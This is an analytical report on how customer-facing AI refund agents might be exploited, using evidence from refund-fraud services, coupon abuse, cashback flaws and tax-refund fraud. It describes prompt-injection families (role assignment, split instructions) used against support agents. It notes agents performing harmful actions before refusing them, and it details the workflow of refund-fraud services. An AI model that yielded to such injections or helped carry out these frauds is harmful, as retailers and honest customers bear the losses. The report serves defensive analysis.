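# Online Markets for Exploiting Customer-Facing AI Agents

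## Customer-facing agents and the people who exploit them

Many companies now let an AI system answer customers who write in about an order, a booking or a bill. Older chatbots gave information and passed customers to staff when money had to move. Newer systems can move the money themselves. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026) lists refunds, changes to account details, bookings and password resets among the powers that companies are giving them. A *deployed agent* is an AI system that deals with a company's customers and can take actions or make commitments for the company.

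An *exploit* is a repeatable way to get something from a system that its owner did not mean to give. People who exploit a deployed agent usually want a *concession*, meaning a refund, replacement, credit or discount that a company grants to a customer. People were getting concessions they had no right to long before companies used AI agents. They lied to call-centre staff, gamed coupon software, and built online communities to swap and sell their methods. Whether the same trade develops around deployed agents depends on how the agents work, who attacks them and what an attack earns.

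### A support agent that can refund £30

An imaginary online shop sells lamps, and its support agent can look up orders and refund up to £30. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, which the shop probably rents from an AI developer. The shop, as the model's *operator*, has written a page of instructions that its software adds to the start of every conversation: be polite, refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, never pay back more than £30. The agent has two tools, small programs that fetch an order and send a refund. The model can only write a request to use a tool, in a fixed format, and ordinary software then carries it out. Before a refund is paid, ordinary code also checks the request and blocks it if the refund is larger than the order's price or is for somebody else's order.

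Suppose a customer writes that a £24 lamp arrived cracked. The software sends the model the instructions, the message and a description of the tools. The model writes a request for the order record, and the software fetches it and adds it to the text. The record shows that the lamp arrived nine days ago, and the model writes a request for a £24 refund. The request passes the checks, the refund goes through and the model writes an apology, all without an employee looking at the exchange.

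The agent is vulnerable because the model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's words as text, and nothing guarantees that it will give the shop's text priority. If the £30 limit exists only in the instructions, a customer can try to write something that gets the model to ignore it, but if the limit is in the code that releases the money, no wording will get more than £30 out of a single request.

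Research on AI agents supports putting the limit in code. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked agents inside simulated copies of commercial software and concluded that protections written into the prompt were not enough. Agents built on two common toolkits often carried out the harmful action before refusing it, and a refusal after payment would not recover a shop's £24. Ali Sarrafi, who runs the AI company Kovant, likewise told Willing that there is a risk unless the guardrails sit outside the agent. Willing also describes a less obvious mistake, in which developers give an agent credentials to edit a balance when it only needs to read one. For large sums, the article recommends that the agent prepare the payment and a person approve it.

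Code outside the model, though, can check a request only against the shop's records, such as prices, dates and account names, and those records do not show whether the lamp was cracked.

### Four routes to an unearned payout

The simplest way to exploit an agent is to make **a false claim that it accepts**. A customer says a lamp arrived damaged when it did not, and the agent pays the claim, as its instructions require. The AI is working correctly, and a human clerk with the same policy and order record would probably have paid too. A better model would not help much unless the shop gave it better evidence, such as a photograph it could trust or the customer's claim history.

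**Persuasion to make an exception** doesn't require lying. The customer admits that the lamp came 40 days ago, explains that it was a present for a sick relative, and asks the agent to bend the 30-day rule. The agent knows the facts and the rule, and gives the refund anyway. Shops want some exceptions, since a rigid agent loses good customers, so the owner has to decide how much discretion to give the agent and accept that people will ask for the most it can offer.

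In **direct prompt injection**, the user types text that makes an agent disregard its operator's instructions. The text targets the rule itself rather than the facts of the case. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, built a set of 100 profit-seeking attacks of this kind on customer-service agents and sorted them into five families. One family assigns the agent a role, and another splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces and gets the agent to put them together. Direct prompt injection can overlap with persuasion. For example, a customer who pretends to be the shop's manager lies, pleads for an exception and tampers with the instructions in the same message.

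The last route is **a flaw in the tools or rules**. For example, the shop's code might cap each refund request at £30 but fail to add up the requests on one order. A customer with an expensive lamp could then collect several refunds without the agent breaking any instruction. Customers could exploit the same flaw through a web form with no AI behind it.

The routes need different repairs. A *patch* is a change to software, prompt or policy that stops an exploit from working, and the *exploit lifetime* is the time from an exploit's first use until the patch. A programmer can add the missing sum to the refund code in an afternoon, once somebody notices the omission. False claims about cracked lamps have no comparable patch, because the shop cannot stop refunding cracked lamps. Persuasion and injection fall between these two cases. The operator can reword the agent's instructions or change the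 model, but neither guarantees that an attacker's next wording will fail.

A *jailbreak* is input that makes an AI model produce what its training or rules forbid, such as dangerous instructions. Jailbreaks use many of the same techniques as direct prompt injection, but they need not involve any company's money. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party rather than the user hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the agent later takes in, and the user may be innocent. Chen and colleagues test both cases where an innocent user faces a hidden adversary and cases where the user is the attacker.

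The person attacking a refund agent is usually the customer. The main exception is a thief who has taken over someone else's account. A customer normally has an account, an order and a delivery address, which gives the company some advantages and gives a serious attacker a reason to use borrowed or invented accounts. The company does not always bear the final loss. Zhang points out that a small fraction of users who win unauthorised concessions can shift the cost to everyone else.

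### Who takes part, and why

The roles in an exploitation community come from the older trade in refunds and coupons. They are categories of activity, not evidence that anyone already does this to AI agents. A *finder* discovers that the lamp shop's code does not add up refunds. A *seller* charges for the discovery or for its result. A *refund service*, for example, is a seller who obtains fraudulent refunds for clients for a fee. A *buyer* pays for either one. A *do-it-yourself user* picks up a free method from a forum and tries it on their own order. If the payout arrives as store credit, a gift card or a second lamp, someone has to turn it into spendable money. This step is the *cash-out*, and some helpers specialise in it for a cut. One person can hold several of these roles, and a finder who exploits the flaw alone and tells no one doesn't need a community.

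Exploits are awkward to sell because a buyer cannot judge a method without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. Economists use the term *lemons market* for a market where bad goods drive out good ones because buyers cannot judge quality. Sellers try to solve this problem with *vouches*, which are public statements by buyers that the seller delivered, often with a screenshot. An exploit also loses value as it spreads, because each new user makes the pattern easier for the company to spot and patch.

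Not everyone in such a community is a criminal. Falsely claiming that a lamp arrived cracked is fraud in most countries, even if the claim is made to a machine. In England and Wales, for example, the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a system that responds without human involvement. The legality of using loopholes is less clear. *Promotion abuse* means taking coupons, sign-up bonuses or rewards more often, or on other terms, than the company intended. It ranges from a shopper who notices that a welcome discount works twice, and uses it without lying, to a person who invents 50 identities. Pranksters get an agent to promise a lamp for a penny and post the screenshot, but never try to collect the lamp.

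A single forum may contain all of this, sometimes in one thread, and a prank can show a fraudster a weakness to exploit. Because the material is mixed, the number of members or posts in a forum is a poor measure of how much money companies are losing.

### How many companies use such agents

The most direct figure comes from Salesforce, which sells AI agents. Its *State of Service* (2026) surveyed 3,075 customer-service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026, and 66% said that their organisation used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. Some organisations use agents only for internal work, but 77% of the companies with agents used them for both customer-facing and internal work. This implies that at least half of the organisations in the survey had customer-facing agents.

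Intercom's *The 2026 Customer Service Transformation Report* (2026), from a rival seller, suggests shallower adoption. It covers 2,470 support professionals surveyed in late 2025. Among senior leaders, 82% said their teams had invested in AI for customer service over the previous year, but only 10% of all respondents described their deployment as mature, meaning fully integrated and working at scale. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May and found that AI spending had risen by 38% and overall service budgets by 2%, though spending does not show how many agents are live.

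Official statistics, by contrast, suggest that few American firms use AI for customer service. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI in any business function at 19.8% in early May, and the share of retailers at about 14%. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), breaks down an earlier figure of 18% by function. The most common uses among adopting firms were sales and marketing, strategy, and IT, with IT third at 41%. Customer service ranked lower, so at most 41% of that 18%, or roughly 7% of all firms, used AI for it, including firms whose AI only helps staff draft replies.

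Most of the gap comes from who is counted. The Census figures give a corner shop the same weight as a national chain, and most firms are small. In the Salesforce survey, four in five respondents worked at companies with more than 300 employees, and all of them worked in customer service, a department many small firms don't have. Weighting can change the result greatly. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared estimates of AI adoption by firms that ranged from 18% in a survey that counted each firm once to 78% in another that weighted firms by employment. Use of agents also varies with company size. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents somewhere in the business, against 22% at smaller ones.

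AI support agents appear to be common at large companies but rare among firms as a whole. Large companies matter more to people who want to exploit these agents, because a single method that works on a big retailer can be used on many orders.

No good figure exists for how many companies let these agents issue refunds. Salesforce reports that AI works alone on 40% of the resolved cases it takes part in, but resolving a case may only mean providing a tracking number. The share of companies whose agents can issue refunds must be smaller than the share that use agents, and some companies seem hesitant to grant that power. PYMNTS's *Merchants Put AI to Work Without Handing Over the Customer* describes a survey of 1,185 merchants in which 46% named pricing as the function they were least willing to hand over to agents, and 42% named fraud, disputes and liability. The survey asked about AI in shopping,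 including agents that buy on a consumer's behalf, so its results do not apply directly to a shop's own support desk. Determining the size of the target would require knowing how much money agents pay out in concessions without human approval, which none of these surveys measured.

### What older communities can stand in for

Little is known about the target, so much of the evidence on how exploitation might develop has to come from refund fraud, promotion abuse and jailbreak sharing. Each resembles attacks on deployed agents in some important respect but is likely to mislead in a different way.

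Refund fraud is the closest match in what the attacker gains. The attacker tells the same lie about the cracked lamp to win the same concession, but tells it to a clerk instead of a model. A clerk deals with one customer at a time and may grow suspicious at the tenth identical story of the week, whereas the lamp shop's agent can hold hundreds of conversations at once and starts each with no memory of the others unless the shop supplies the history. However, a clerk may also give in out of tiredness or embarrassment. Prices and success rates from refund fraud therefore reflect a slower business in which people judge the claims.

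In promotion abuse, software already grants the discount without human review to anyone who meets its conditions, so thousands of people can use one person's discovery until the company patches it. This makes promotion abuse the best available guide to how quickly exploits of AI agents could spread. But a coupon code involves no conversation and generally works for everybody or nobody, while a language model can answer the same message differently on two occasions. Someone who bought a method for exploiting the lamp shop's agent and got nothing could not easily tell whether the seller had cheated them, the shop had fixed the flaw, or the attempt had been unlucky.

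Jailbreak sharing is the only one of the three that concerns AI models directly. It offers evidence on how people find, improve and share wordings that work, and on how developers respond. But a jailbreak usually earns no money. The reward is text, which needs no order, delivery address or cash-out, and a person who posts a jailbreak for others to admire gives up very little. Someone who found a wording that paid £30 each time would have a reason to keep it secret.

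## How refund fraud is sold as a service

A refund service sells a result, so the client does not have to learn how to deceive a retailer, and the seller does not have to reveal a method that the client could then use without paying. Two large studies describe this trade from the inside. In both, the fraudsters mostly deceived human customer-service staff, so any conclusion the studies support about deployed AI agents is an inference from an older system.

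### One order from purchase to fee

Suppose a client buys a $1,000 laptop from a large online retailer and wants a refund while keeping the laptop. *Having Your Cake and Eating It* (Sun, Oest and colleagues, 2021) divides this kind of fraud into preparation, execution and monetisation.

During preparation, the client finds a seller through a forum advertisement, moves to a private chat and agrees a fee, normally a percentage of the refund. The seller then asks for the details needed to impersonate the client. One form that Sun and colleagues reprint has 19 questions, on matters such as the order number, the price, the name and address on the account, and whether anyone signed for the parcel.

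The seller starts the fraud by contacting the retailer and claiming, for example, that a laptop never arrived. Non-delivery was the most common false claim in the forums, though sellers also claimed that boxes were empty, items were missing, or goods were wrong or broken. Sellers tended to be polite and tell sympathetic stories. They preferred the telephone to chat or email, because a clerk on a call has less time to notice anything odd.

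Sometimes the story is enough to get a refund. When the retailer also asks for evidence or a return, the seller can pay specialists to provide it. Forgers supply edited photos and receipts, and others send back a parcel without the laptop in it. Some sellers also buy stolen customer accounts, along with a service that floods the real owner's inbox to hide the retailer's refund notice.

These specialists adapt to what retailers demand. Sun and colleagues reported that sellers preferred not to provide police reports, and suggested that retailers ask for one when a customer says a parcel is missing. Amazon's *Exposing the criminal networks behind refund fraud* describes a lawsuit the company filed in April 2026 against a group that used fake police reports to get refunds.

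If the client used their own account and the retailer refunds their card, nobody has to convert the refund into cash. With a stolen account, a refund to the original card would go to the victim, so the seller asks for a gift card or a replacement laptop and then has to turn it into cash. One gift-card buyer in the forums offered 70% of face value. A replacement can go to a reshipping company, which provides a third-party address, and then to someone with a trusted account on a resale site. Some sellers instead have the client name a product and pay a discounted price for it, then buy it with refunds from unrelated orders.

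Finally, the client pays the fee. If the fee is $200, the client has a laptop for a fifth of its price, and the retailer has lost the laptop and the $1,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dearborn, Michigan man, who used fake refund scheme to defraud retailers* describes a real case that followed the same pattern. Two residents of Snohomish County, Washington, ordered thousands of dollars of merchandise and gave their details to a service called Simple Refunds. Its operator or his staff impersonated them and said the goods had not arrived, and the two residents kept everything.

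Most of this chain would stay the same if the retailer replaced its clerks with an AI agent. The agent would take over the conversation, and perhaps the decision to ask for evidence. The forgers, reshippers and gift-card buyers are already in business and have no reason to care whether a clerk or an agent approved the refund.

### Four forums and one Telegram group

Sun and colleagues collected about 559,000 threads from four forums on the ordinary web. For one forum, Nulled, they used a database leaked in a breach, which included private messages. They read 1,000 threads from each forum and labelled each thread as an advertisement for a refund service, a request to buy, a discussion, or unrelated. They then trained a classifier on the labelled threads and used it to sort the full collection. Its F1 score, which falls when it misses relevant threads or flags irrelevant ones, was 0.88 out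 of 1.

About a tenth of the threads concerned refund services. The researchers identified 2,251 sellers, of whom 1,031 named the retailers they would target, and the advertisements listed 264 retailers in total. These numbers are good evidence that the trade was large and open, but they do not show how many services were active at any one time, because the posts date from 2005 to early 2019 and someone can advertise a refund service without ever obtaining a refund.

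The researchers joined the Telegram group of one well-known seller and recorded 17,898 messages from 1,076 members between 16 November 2019 and 28 February 2020. Clients posted 227 screenshots of refund confirmations, 85 of which showed an amount. Those 85 refunds totaled $81,159, an average of about $955.

Sun and colleagues treat this sum as a minimum because many screenshots hid the amount and many clients posted nothing. That is reasonable if the screenshots are real, but the researchers could not authenticate all of them and also found that sellers reuse one another's screenshots. Two large American retailers did confirm several successful frauds, including a $374.30 refund to someone who said a parcel had not arrived.

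The study also estimated how long newcomers take to learn. It found 94 people who had asked for help on the forums, reported a failed attempt and later reported a success. Half reported their first success within 46.7 days of joining, and 80% within 293 days. The paper concludes that half of novices learn to defraud merchants within 47 days, but the data don't support such a broad claim. The 94 exclude anyone who failed and gave up, and anyone who succeeded at the first try. The times are also based on the dates of the posts, which may be later than the frauds. The figure is best read as the time that successful learners took, and it doesn't measure a newcomer's chance of success.

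Sun and colleagues found 116 people who first posted requests to buy a refund service and later advertised their own. Half made the change within 67 days and 80% within 259 days. The researchers followed one user in detail. He or she first tried to hire a seller, then tried to buy a forged image 51 days after joining the forum, and was advertising a service by day 142.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second defendant in organized refunding fraud ring sentenced to 30 months*, the man behind a service called Ressu Refunds learned the scam from the operator of Simple Refunds and later took over that business too. The operator of Simple Refunds also sold a $6,000 mentorship programme to people who wanted to start their own refund services.

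These learning times don't apply directly to AI agents, because newcomers learn more than how to handle a clerk. They also learn other things, such as which orders attract an investigation and where to sell a gift card. An agent that was easier to fool than a clerk would shorten only the time spent learning to handle the conversation. It might also reduce demand for refund services, because more clients could manage the conversation themselves.

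### Why sellers prefer large retailers

Sellers told each other to target big companies and leave small shops alone. Sun and colleagues explain this mainly by how large retailers treat customers. These retailers have well-staffed service departments and will risk a loss to keep a customer happy, so their staff grant concessions more readily. Large retailers also bring sellers more business, since many potential clients already shop there. One top-rated seller listed 157 merchants in eight categories, with Amazon in a category of its own.

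It may be rational for a retailer to keep its refund policy generous even when it knows about the fraud. If one missing-parcel claim in 20 is false, demanding proof from everyone inconveniences 19 honest customers for each dishonest one. Sun and colleagues asked 236 online workers in North America how they would react to such a demand, and 31% said they would stop buying from the merchant. The paper acknowledges that people do not always do what they say in surveys, but a retailer could lose far more than the price of a laptop if even a fraction of them stopped buying.

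Forum members also defended their choice of targets on moral grounds, arguing that a rich corporation would not miss the money and scolding people who defrauded small restaurants. This is partly self-justification, though the moral and commercial reasons lead to the same targets.

Sellers reported that refund fraud against large retailers failed when an order was expensive enough to trigger an investigation, the account had a history of claims, the retailer wanted evidence that was hard to forge, or someone had to show up in person. Many sellers therefore set a maximum order value for each retailer. Some could also bypass the retailer's staff by filing a claim with the payment company. One of the companies that worked with the researchers said some merchants do not actively contest such claims.

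Refund services prefer to target large companies, which surveys find are also more likely to have deployed agents. If a company's agent grants concessions freely, these services are the most likely to discover it, because they already test that company's refund process every day.

### How members keep their methods current

The second study, *Return to sender*, is much more recent. Button, Cross and colleagues studied refund fraud on the forums Nulled and Cracked and on Telegram, with funding from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation. The University of Portsmouth (2026) announced the results on 21 May 2026, but the researchers had finished collecting data in December 2024.

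Button and colleagues gathered 494,267 posts from 23,439 accounts on three platforms. Only 2,636 of the accounts, about one in nine, had posted ten times or more. The total counts a person with an account on all three platforms three times, but it leaves out people who only read or who contact sellers privately. To allow for them, the researchers used a multiplier from other research on hidden online communities, and they suggest that 60,000 to 90,000 people may be involved. That range assumes that refund fraud has a similar proportion of silent participants to those communities.

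The researchers read only a small part of this material closely. They picked five threads or channels at random from each platform, and one Telegram channel contained 98% of the posts in that sample. They then added a second large channel because its posts often mentioned the UK and insiders. Their account of how members behave is therefore based mostly on two channels. It is detailed and plausible, but other groups may work differently.

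Members of these channels refined their methods by constantly asking each other about particular retailers. A member would ask whether a certain shop still refunded missing parcels, up to what amount, and whether a new account would work. Others replied with their own recent results or news of a change in procedure. When a retailer fixed a weakness, members called it "patched" and looked for weaknesses at other retailers. Someone who followed the discussion could learn which retailers were currently vulnerable without risking an order.

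Sellers also ran trials. One announced a test of a new method against Amazon in France, Germany and the UK and invited clients to take part. Volunteers would pay a non-refundable fee of 100, in an unstated currency, plus a percentage of any refund. Clients would therefore be paying to test the method, and they would be putting their own orders and accounts at risk if it failed.

How long a method lasts before a retailer patches it largely determines how much effort the method is worth, but neither study measures this. The channels do show that members don't expect methods to last and that they track each retailer separately. They would therefore probably notice quickly if a retailer gave refund decisions to an AI agent, and tell each other what the agent accepted.

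*Return to sender* describes no fraud against AI agents, but this is weak evidence that none was happening. Its data end before much of the recent growth in agents, and some of the quoted posts are far older, including one about an email Amazon sent in December 2020. Police also took both forums offline in early 2025, although Cracked was back by April. The trade has continued. In November 2026, *Holiday Retail Fraud* (Lojo, 2026) reported that the security company Flashpoint was again describing refund schemes against retailers.

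### Insiders

Some refund services bribe insiders instead of deceiving the retailer's staff. An insider in customer service can approve a false refund, while one in a warehouse or delivery company can falsely record a parcel as lost or returned.

Button and colleagues found few references to insiders in their random sample. They found more in the second channel, but they had chosen it partly for that reason, so the study does not show how common insiders are. Sellers valued them. One advertised a Walmart insider as a special service with its own price, and a member asked whether the insider worked at weekends. Because an insider is a good selling point, sellers had a motive to invent one, and rivals often accused them of doing so.

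Criminal cases provide firmer evidence. Simple Refunds and Ressu Refunds recruited people at UPS and the US Postal Service who entered false scans into tracking histories. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Members of "Noir's Luxury Refunds" Telegram Channel Sentenced to Prison* says another group recruited customer-service representatives to issue refunds. Employees can also help unknowingly. Frank on Fraud's *Amazon Launches Legal Blitz On Pro Refunder Ring* summarises a complaint in which Amazon alleged that a service called REKK tricked a warehouse worker so that Amazon's systems would show five iPads as returned.

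An AI agent cannot take a bribe, so a company that replaced its clerks with one would prevent fraud sellers from bribing clerks to approve refunds. It would not stop couriers from entering false scans, and those couriers might become more valuable to the sellers. A careful company checks its agent's decisions against its own records, but a false scan corrupts those records, so the agent would be correct to approve the refund based on the information it had.

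### How much money is involved

The University of Portsmouth announced that refund fraud could be costing British online retailers up to £5.76 billion a year. Button and colleagues calculated this high estimate by multiplying UK online sales in 2024 (£127 billion) by an assumed share of goods that customers return and an assumed share of returns that are fraudulent. They did not get it from the forums or from British retailers' losses. They also published a low estimate of £317 million and a middle one of £2.3 billion. The other combinations in this table are calculated the same way.

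| Share of sales returned | Value of returns | 5% fraudulent | 10% fraudulent | 15.14% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £6.35 billion | **£317 million** | £635 million | £961 million |
| 18.1% | £22.9 billion | £1.1 billion | **£2.3 billion** | £3.5 billion |
| 30% | £38.1 billion | £1.9 billion | £3.8 billion | **£5.76 billion** |

The highest estimate is 18 times the lowest, and all of that difference comes from the assumptions. The report calls £2.3 billion a median, but it comes from choosing a middle value for each rate.

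The fraud rates are the weaker part. The 15.14% comes from Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry* (2024), which estimates that American retailers lost $103 billion to fraudulent and abusive returns and claims. Appriss Retail sells fraud-prevention software and based the rate on its clients' transactions. The figure covers both physical and online shops, and the report discusses abuses such as returning shoplifted goods, wearing clothes before sending them back, and collusion by employees. We can therefore infer little from such a broad rate about refund services, especially those in Britain.

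Button and colleagues use a low rate of 5% in their calculation, although they cite a Mastercard report for a rate of 7% and a loss of $101 billion. At 7%, their lowest estimate would be about £445 million. They also present the $101 billion as evidence from a second report that reached a similar conclusion, but Digital Commerce 360 (2025) gives the same sum as Appriss Retail's total for 2023, or nearly 14% of returns. The two American estimates are probably Appriss Retail's figures for consecutive years.

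Estimates differ even on the total value of returns. Appriss Retail puts it at $685 billion for the United States in 2024, while *2024 Consumer Returns in the Retail Industry* (2024), from the National Retail Federation, a trade association, projected $890 billion based on a survey of merchants.

A smaller figure in the Appriss Retail report is more useful here because it covers the claims that refund services specialise in and that a support agent would handle. The report attributes about $21 billion to fraud and abuse in "claims and appeasements", which arise when customers report missing deliveries, damage or defects. That is about 1.4% of American online sales, and the same share of British online sales would be £1.8 billion. The figure is a vendor's estimate, and it includes people who lie about their own orders without hiring a refund service.

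Adding up what fraudsters say they have stolen is no better. Button and colleagues warn that a seller can invent vouches to attract clients, and that other members exaggerate to impress each other. They found 654 claimed amounts totaling $1.58 million, with a median of $1,032 and a mean of $2,419. The largest, $200,000, came from a member who said he knew people who had made that much in a month. Excluding it reduces the total by an eighth and the mean to about $2,100.

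The typical size of a refund is more believable than the totals because prosecutors have reported a similar figure. Ressu Refunds obtained more than 3,000 refunds worth at least $5.3 million over eight months, or roughly $1,750 each, which is between the median and the mean of the boasts. Services differ widely in scale. Amazon's *Operation Chargeback* says that the Artemis Refund Group took just over $774,000 from Amazon through 249 customer accounts in more than four years, although the group also defrauded other retailers.

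Ressu Refunds was taking about $8 million a year, so about 2,600 services of that size would have to exist to account for the whole $21 billion. Sun and colleagues found 2,251 sellers of any size, in posts that span 13 years and several continents. Unless the trade has grown enormously since then, most of the $21 billion must come from customers who lie for themselves, or from claims that Appriss Retail wrongly counts as abuse.

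## How promotion abuse and payment errors spread

Clients of a refund service pay a stranger to lie to a retailer, but people can often exploit a faulty discount themselves without lying to anyone. Suppose the lamp shop offers new customers £10 off, but its checkout doesn't record who has already used the code. A customer tries the code again out of curiosity, gets another £10 off and posts the news in a bargain-hunting group. Readers don't need vouches because they can test the tip in a minute, and the customer can no longer sell it because it is public. The exploit ends when somebody at the shop notices the redemptions and cancels the code.

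In 2019, a loophole on the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo gave users unlimited coupons worth about US$15 each, according to Borak in *Why Chinese tech companies fear the "Wool-Pulling Party"*. The company lost around US$1.4 million before it fixed the loophole. Early reports put the loss at 20 billion yuan, but the magazine The World of Chinese later put it at no more than tens of millions of yuan, so the first figure was at least 200 times too high.

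The evidence on how such exploits spread comes from coupons, cashback, tax refunds and cash machines. None of it concerns deployed agents.

### The "wool party" and its hired customers

People in China call those who repeatedly exploit discounts the "wool party". The name goes back to a 1999 comedy sketch about a shepherdess accused of taking her work unit's wool to knit her husband a sweater. Early members opened extra accounts in the names of relatives. Much of this activity is ordinary thrift. McDonald and Li (2020), in *Pulling the sheep's wool*, describe the practice as part of daily life for workers at a factory in south-east China.

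Organised groups get around per-account limits by hiring people or buying accounts. *Into the Deep Web* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) calls this *bonus hunting*. If a shop sells heavily discounted phones, a bonus hunter pays workers to order them, has them shipped to addresses the hunter controls, and resells them. To study the trade, the researchers built a chatbot that posed as a small-time worker looking for jobs and supplies. It talked to 470 people from 150 underground chat groups.

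Fake accounts were cheap. Chinese shopping platforms usually ask for a phone number at registration, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards would supply a number and its verification code for about four cents. Finished accounts cost between $0.10 and $4.50. Wang and colleagues tracked the stock of one popular account shop for 16 months and calculated that it sold at least 5.7 million accounts for $771,000, or about 14 cents each. They also bought some accounts and saw the stock fall by the number they had bought, which makes their figure more reliable than a seller's own claim. The figure includes an unknown number of accounts sold to merchants who wanted to fake their own sales figures, rather than to bonus hunters.

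An account limit does little to stop someone who can, as in the paper's example, buy another account for 14 cents and earn a $7.50 bonus. Stricter identity checks may do more. In early 2018 the shop's stock dropped sharply and its prices rose, and the researchers suggest that a large retailer's new checks were the reason. They also estimated that one bonus hunter could take in $16,700 a month before costs, assuming workers completed every order the hunter requested.

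Many hired customers are not professional fraudsters. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 315 cases that staff at Meituan, a Chinese retail platform, reported in the second half of 2024. The cases involved 5,373 people and just over 10,000 transactions, an average of about 17 people per case and two transactions per person. Some organisers recruited shoppers to buy subsidised oil, milk and beer for resale. In other cases, local dealers who earned cashback on sales had friends and relatives place orders. Most participants also shopped normally, and some did not know the platform's rules.

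Meituan estimated its annual loss at about $10 million, or roughly two cents for each of its 470 million users. The cases came mainly from delivery drivers and dealers who noticed odd shipments, so they probably over-represent groups that move bulky goods and miss many people who reuse coupons at home. Many exploits also expired without a patch, because 52% of Meituan's promotions lasted less than three days.

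Bonus hunters who cannot resell goods need another way to turn promotions into cash. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in a Southeast Asian ride market in late 2025. Thousands of fake passenger accounts used promotional codes to cover most or all of the fare for trips that never took place. The codes became cash when the company paid the few hundred drivers who took part.

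### Rewards that survive a refund

Some exploits depend on two features that work correctly on their own. In interviews for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), a merchant described buyers who ordered enough items to get a bulk discount, then returned most of them and kept the rest at the reduced price. The discount was valid when they paid and the returns were allowed, but nothing recalculated the discount afterwards.

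Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, studied the same kind of flaw in cashback cards. Suppose a customer buys something for $100 with a card that pays 5% cashback, transfers the $5 reward to a bank account, and then returns the goods for a full refund. The card company should take back the $5, but if its software ignores refunds, the customer keeps the reward without having lied to anyone. Rashid and Rath call this a "double dip".

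They state the rule that the software should enforce as a limit on each customer's total reward:

*rewards held + rewards already cashed ≤ f(purchases − refunds)*

The function *f* contains the programme's rates and caps. For a simple 5% card, *f* is 5% of net spending. In the example, net spending is zero after the refund, so the limit is also zero, but the customer still has the $5 reward. To enforce the rule, the company must record the reward for each purchase and, when the shop refunds part or all of the price, take back the same share of the reward. If the shop refunds $40 of the $100 purchase, the company takes back 40% of the $5, or $2. If the customer has already cashed out the reward, the balance goes below zero and later rewards pay off the debt.

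Rashid and Rath tested this with small purchases on their own accounts at six American card companies, which they do not name.

| Company | When customers can use a reward | What happens after a refund |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minutes to hours after the purchase settles | The company takes nothing back |
| B | At the end of the billing period | The company takes nothing back if the refund comes in a later period |
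| C | Soon after the purchase settles | The company deducts the reward at once |
| D and E | At the end of the billing period | The company deducts the reward at the end of the period |
| F | Within about three business days | The company deducts the reward at the end of the period |

The paper rates C, D and E as fully robust but F as only partly robust, because a customer of F can cash a reward, return the goods and then stop using the card, leaving the debt unpaid. That distinction seems too sharp, since a customer of C, D or E who had already cashed the reward could also stop using the card.

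Company A capped the reward at $50 a month, so one customer could gain at most $600 a year. Rashid and Rath multiply this by possible numbers of users. If 1% of a million customers took the maximum, the company would lose $6 million a year. Under their other assumptions, the losses range from $60,000 to $300 million. These figures are projections, since the researchers did not measure how many customers there are or what share of them exploit the flaw.

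They reported the flaw to Company A on 25 October 2025. In January 2026 the company confirmed it as a known vulnerability, which suggests it had already heard of the problem. The paper mentions no fix more than 150 days after the report.

A deployed agent could create the same problem with concessions. If the lamp shop's agent gives a customer £5 for a late delivery and the customer then returns the lamp, the shop has to decide whether the customer can keep the £5. Programmers will find it harder to list every case in advance if the agent can invent new combinations of credits and discounts.

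### The Australian GST refund fraud

Goods and services tax (GST) is Australia's 10% sales tax, and registered businesses can reclaim the GST they pay on purchases. The Australian Taxation Office's page *Operation Protego* describes a fraud in which people invented a business, registered it and claimed GST refunds for fictitious trade. Unlike the cashback customers, they had to lie, but they did not need much skill, and promoters spread the scheme on social media.

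ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reconstructed the timeline in a 2024 report. Tip-offs about false refunds began to rise in July 2021, and banks began reporting growing numbers of suspicious payments that December. In January 2022, new risk-scoring software flagged more refunds than the tax office's staff could handle. The tax office launched Operation Protego in April, moved about 470 staff to the work and warned the public on 6 May. Some people continued after the warning, including one man, later jailed, who lodged false claims until September 2022.

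The tax office estimated that more than 57,000 people took part. By the end of June 2023 it had billed them for A$2.0 billion, or about A$35,000 each, and had stopped another A$2.7 billion before payment. Two months later it had recovered A$123 million, about 6% of the bill.

Many of the 57,000 were probably first-time offenders, but nobody has published how many had a criminal record. About 30% tried a second time and 10% a third, though the tax office's crackdown may have stopped others from trying again. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, some young TikTok users promoted the fraud as a "money hack". One judge described an offender's conduct as more opportunistic than planned.

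Some offenders were more organised. Some participants said they had given their login details to a third party, who filed the claims and took a share, much as a refund service would. Other people were victims of identity theft, but the tax office could not say how many. It also investigated about 150 of its own officials, most of them former contractors or employees, and took action against 12.

The consequences have lasted for years. The ATO's *False claims, real consequences for GST fraud* (2025) reports that 130 people had been sentenced by August 2025, about one in 440 participants. In October 2026 a court sentenced a man to two years in prison for claims he made in March and April 2022, and ordered him to repay the A$57,064 he had received. Most participants are more likely to be left with a debt to the ATO, which keeps it on their record and takes any future tax refunds to reduce it.

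### The Chase cheque error

American banks often let customers withdraw part of a cheque's value before the cheque clears. PYMNTS's *J.P. Morgan Sues TikTok Users Over ATM 'Glitch'* explains that in the summer of 2024, an error at Chase, JPMorgan Chase's retail bank, let customers withdraw the full amount. People deposited worthless cheques at cash machines and withdrew the money before the cheques bounced. Knowingly depositing a bad cheque is fraud, though many seem to have thought they had found a loophole.

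The trend grew in August. In *The viral 'Chase bank glitch' is actually a crime*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports many videos over the Labor Day weekend, which ended on 2 September. Chase told Fortune (2024) that month that it had dealt with the problem. The bank has not published the exact time of the fix, but the exploit appears to have lasted days or weeks.

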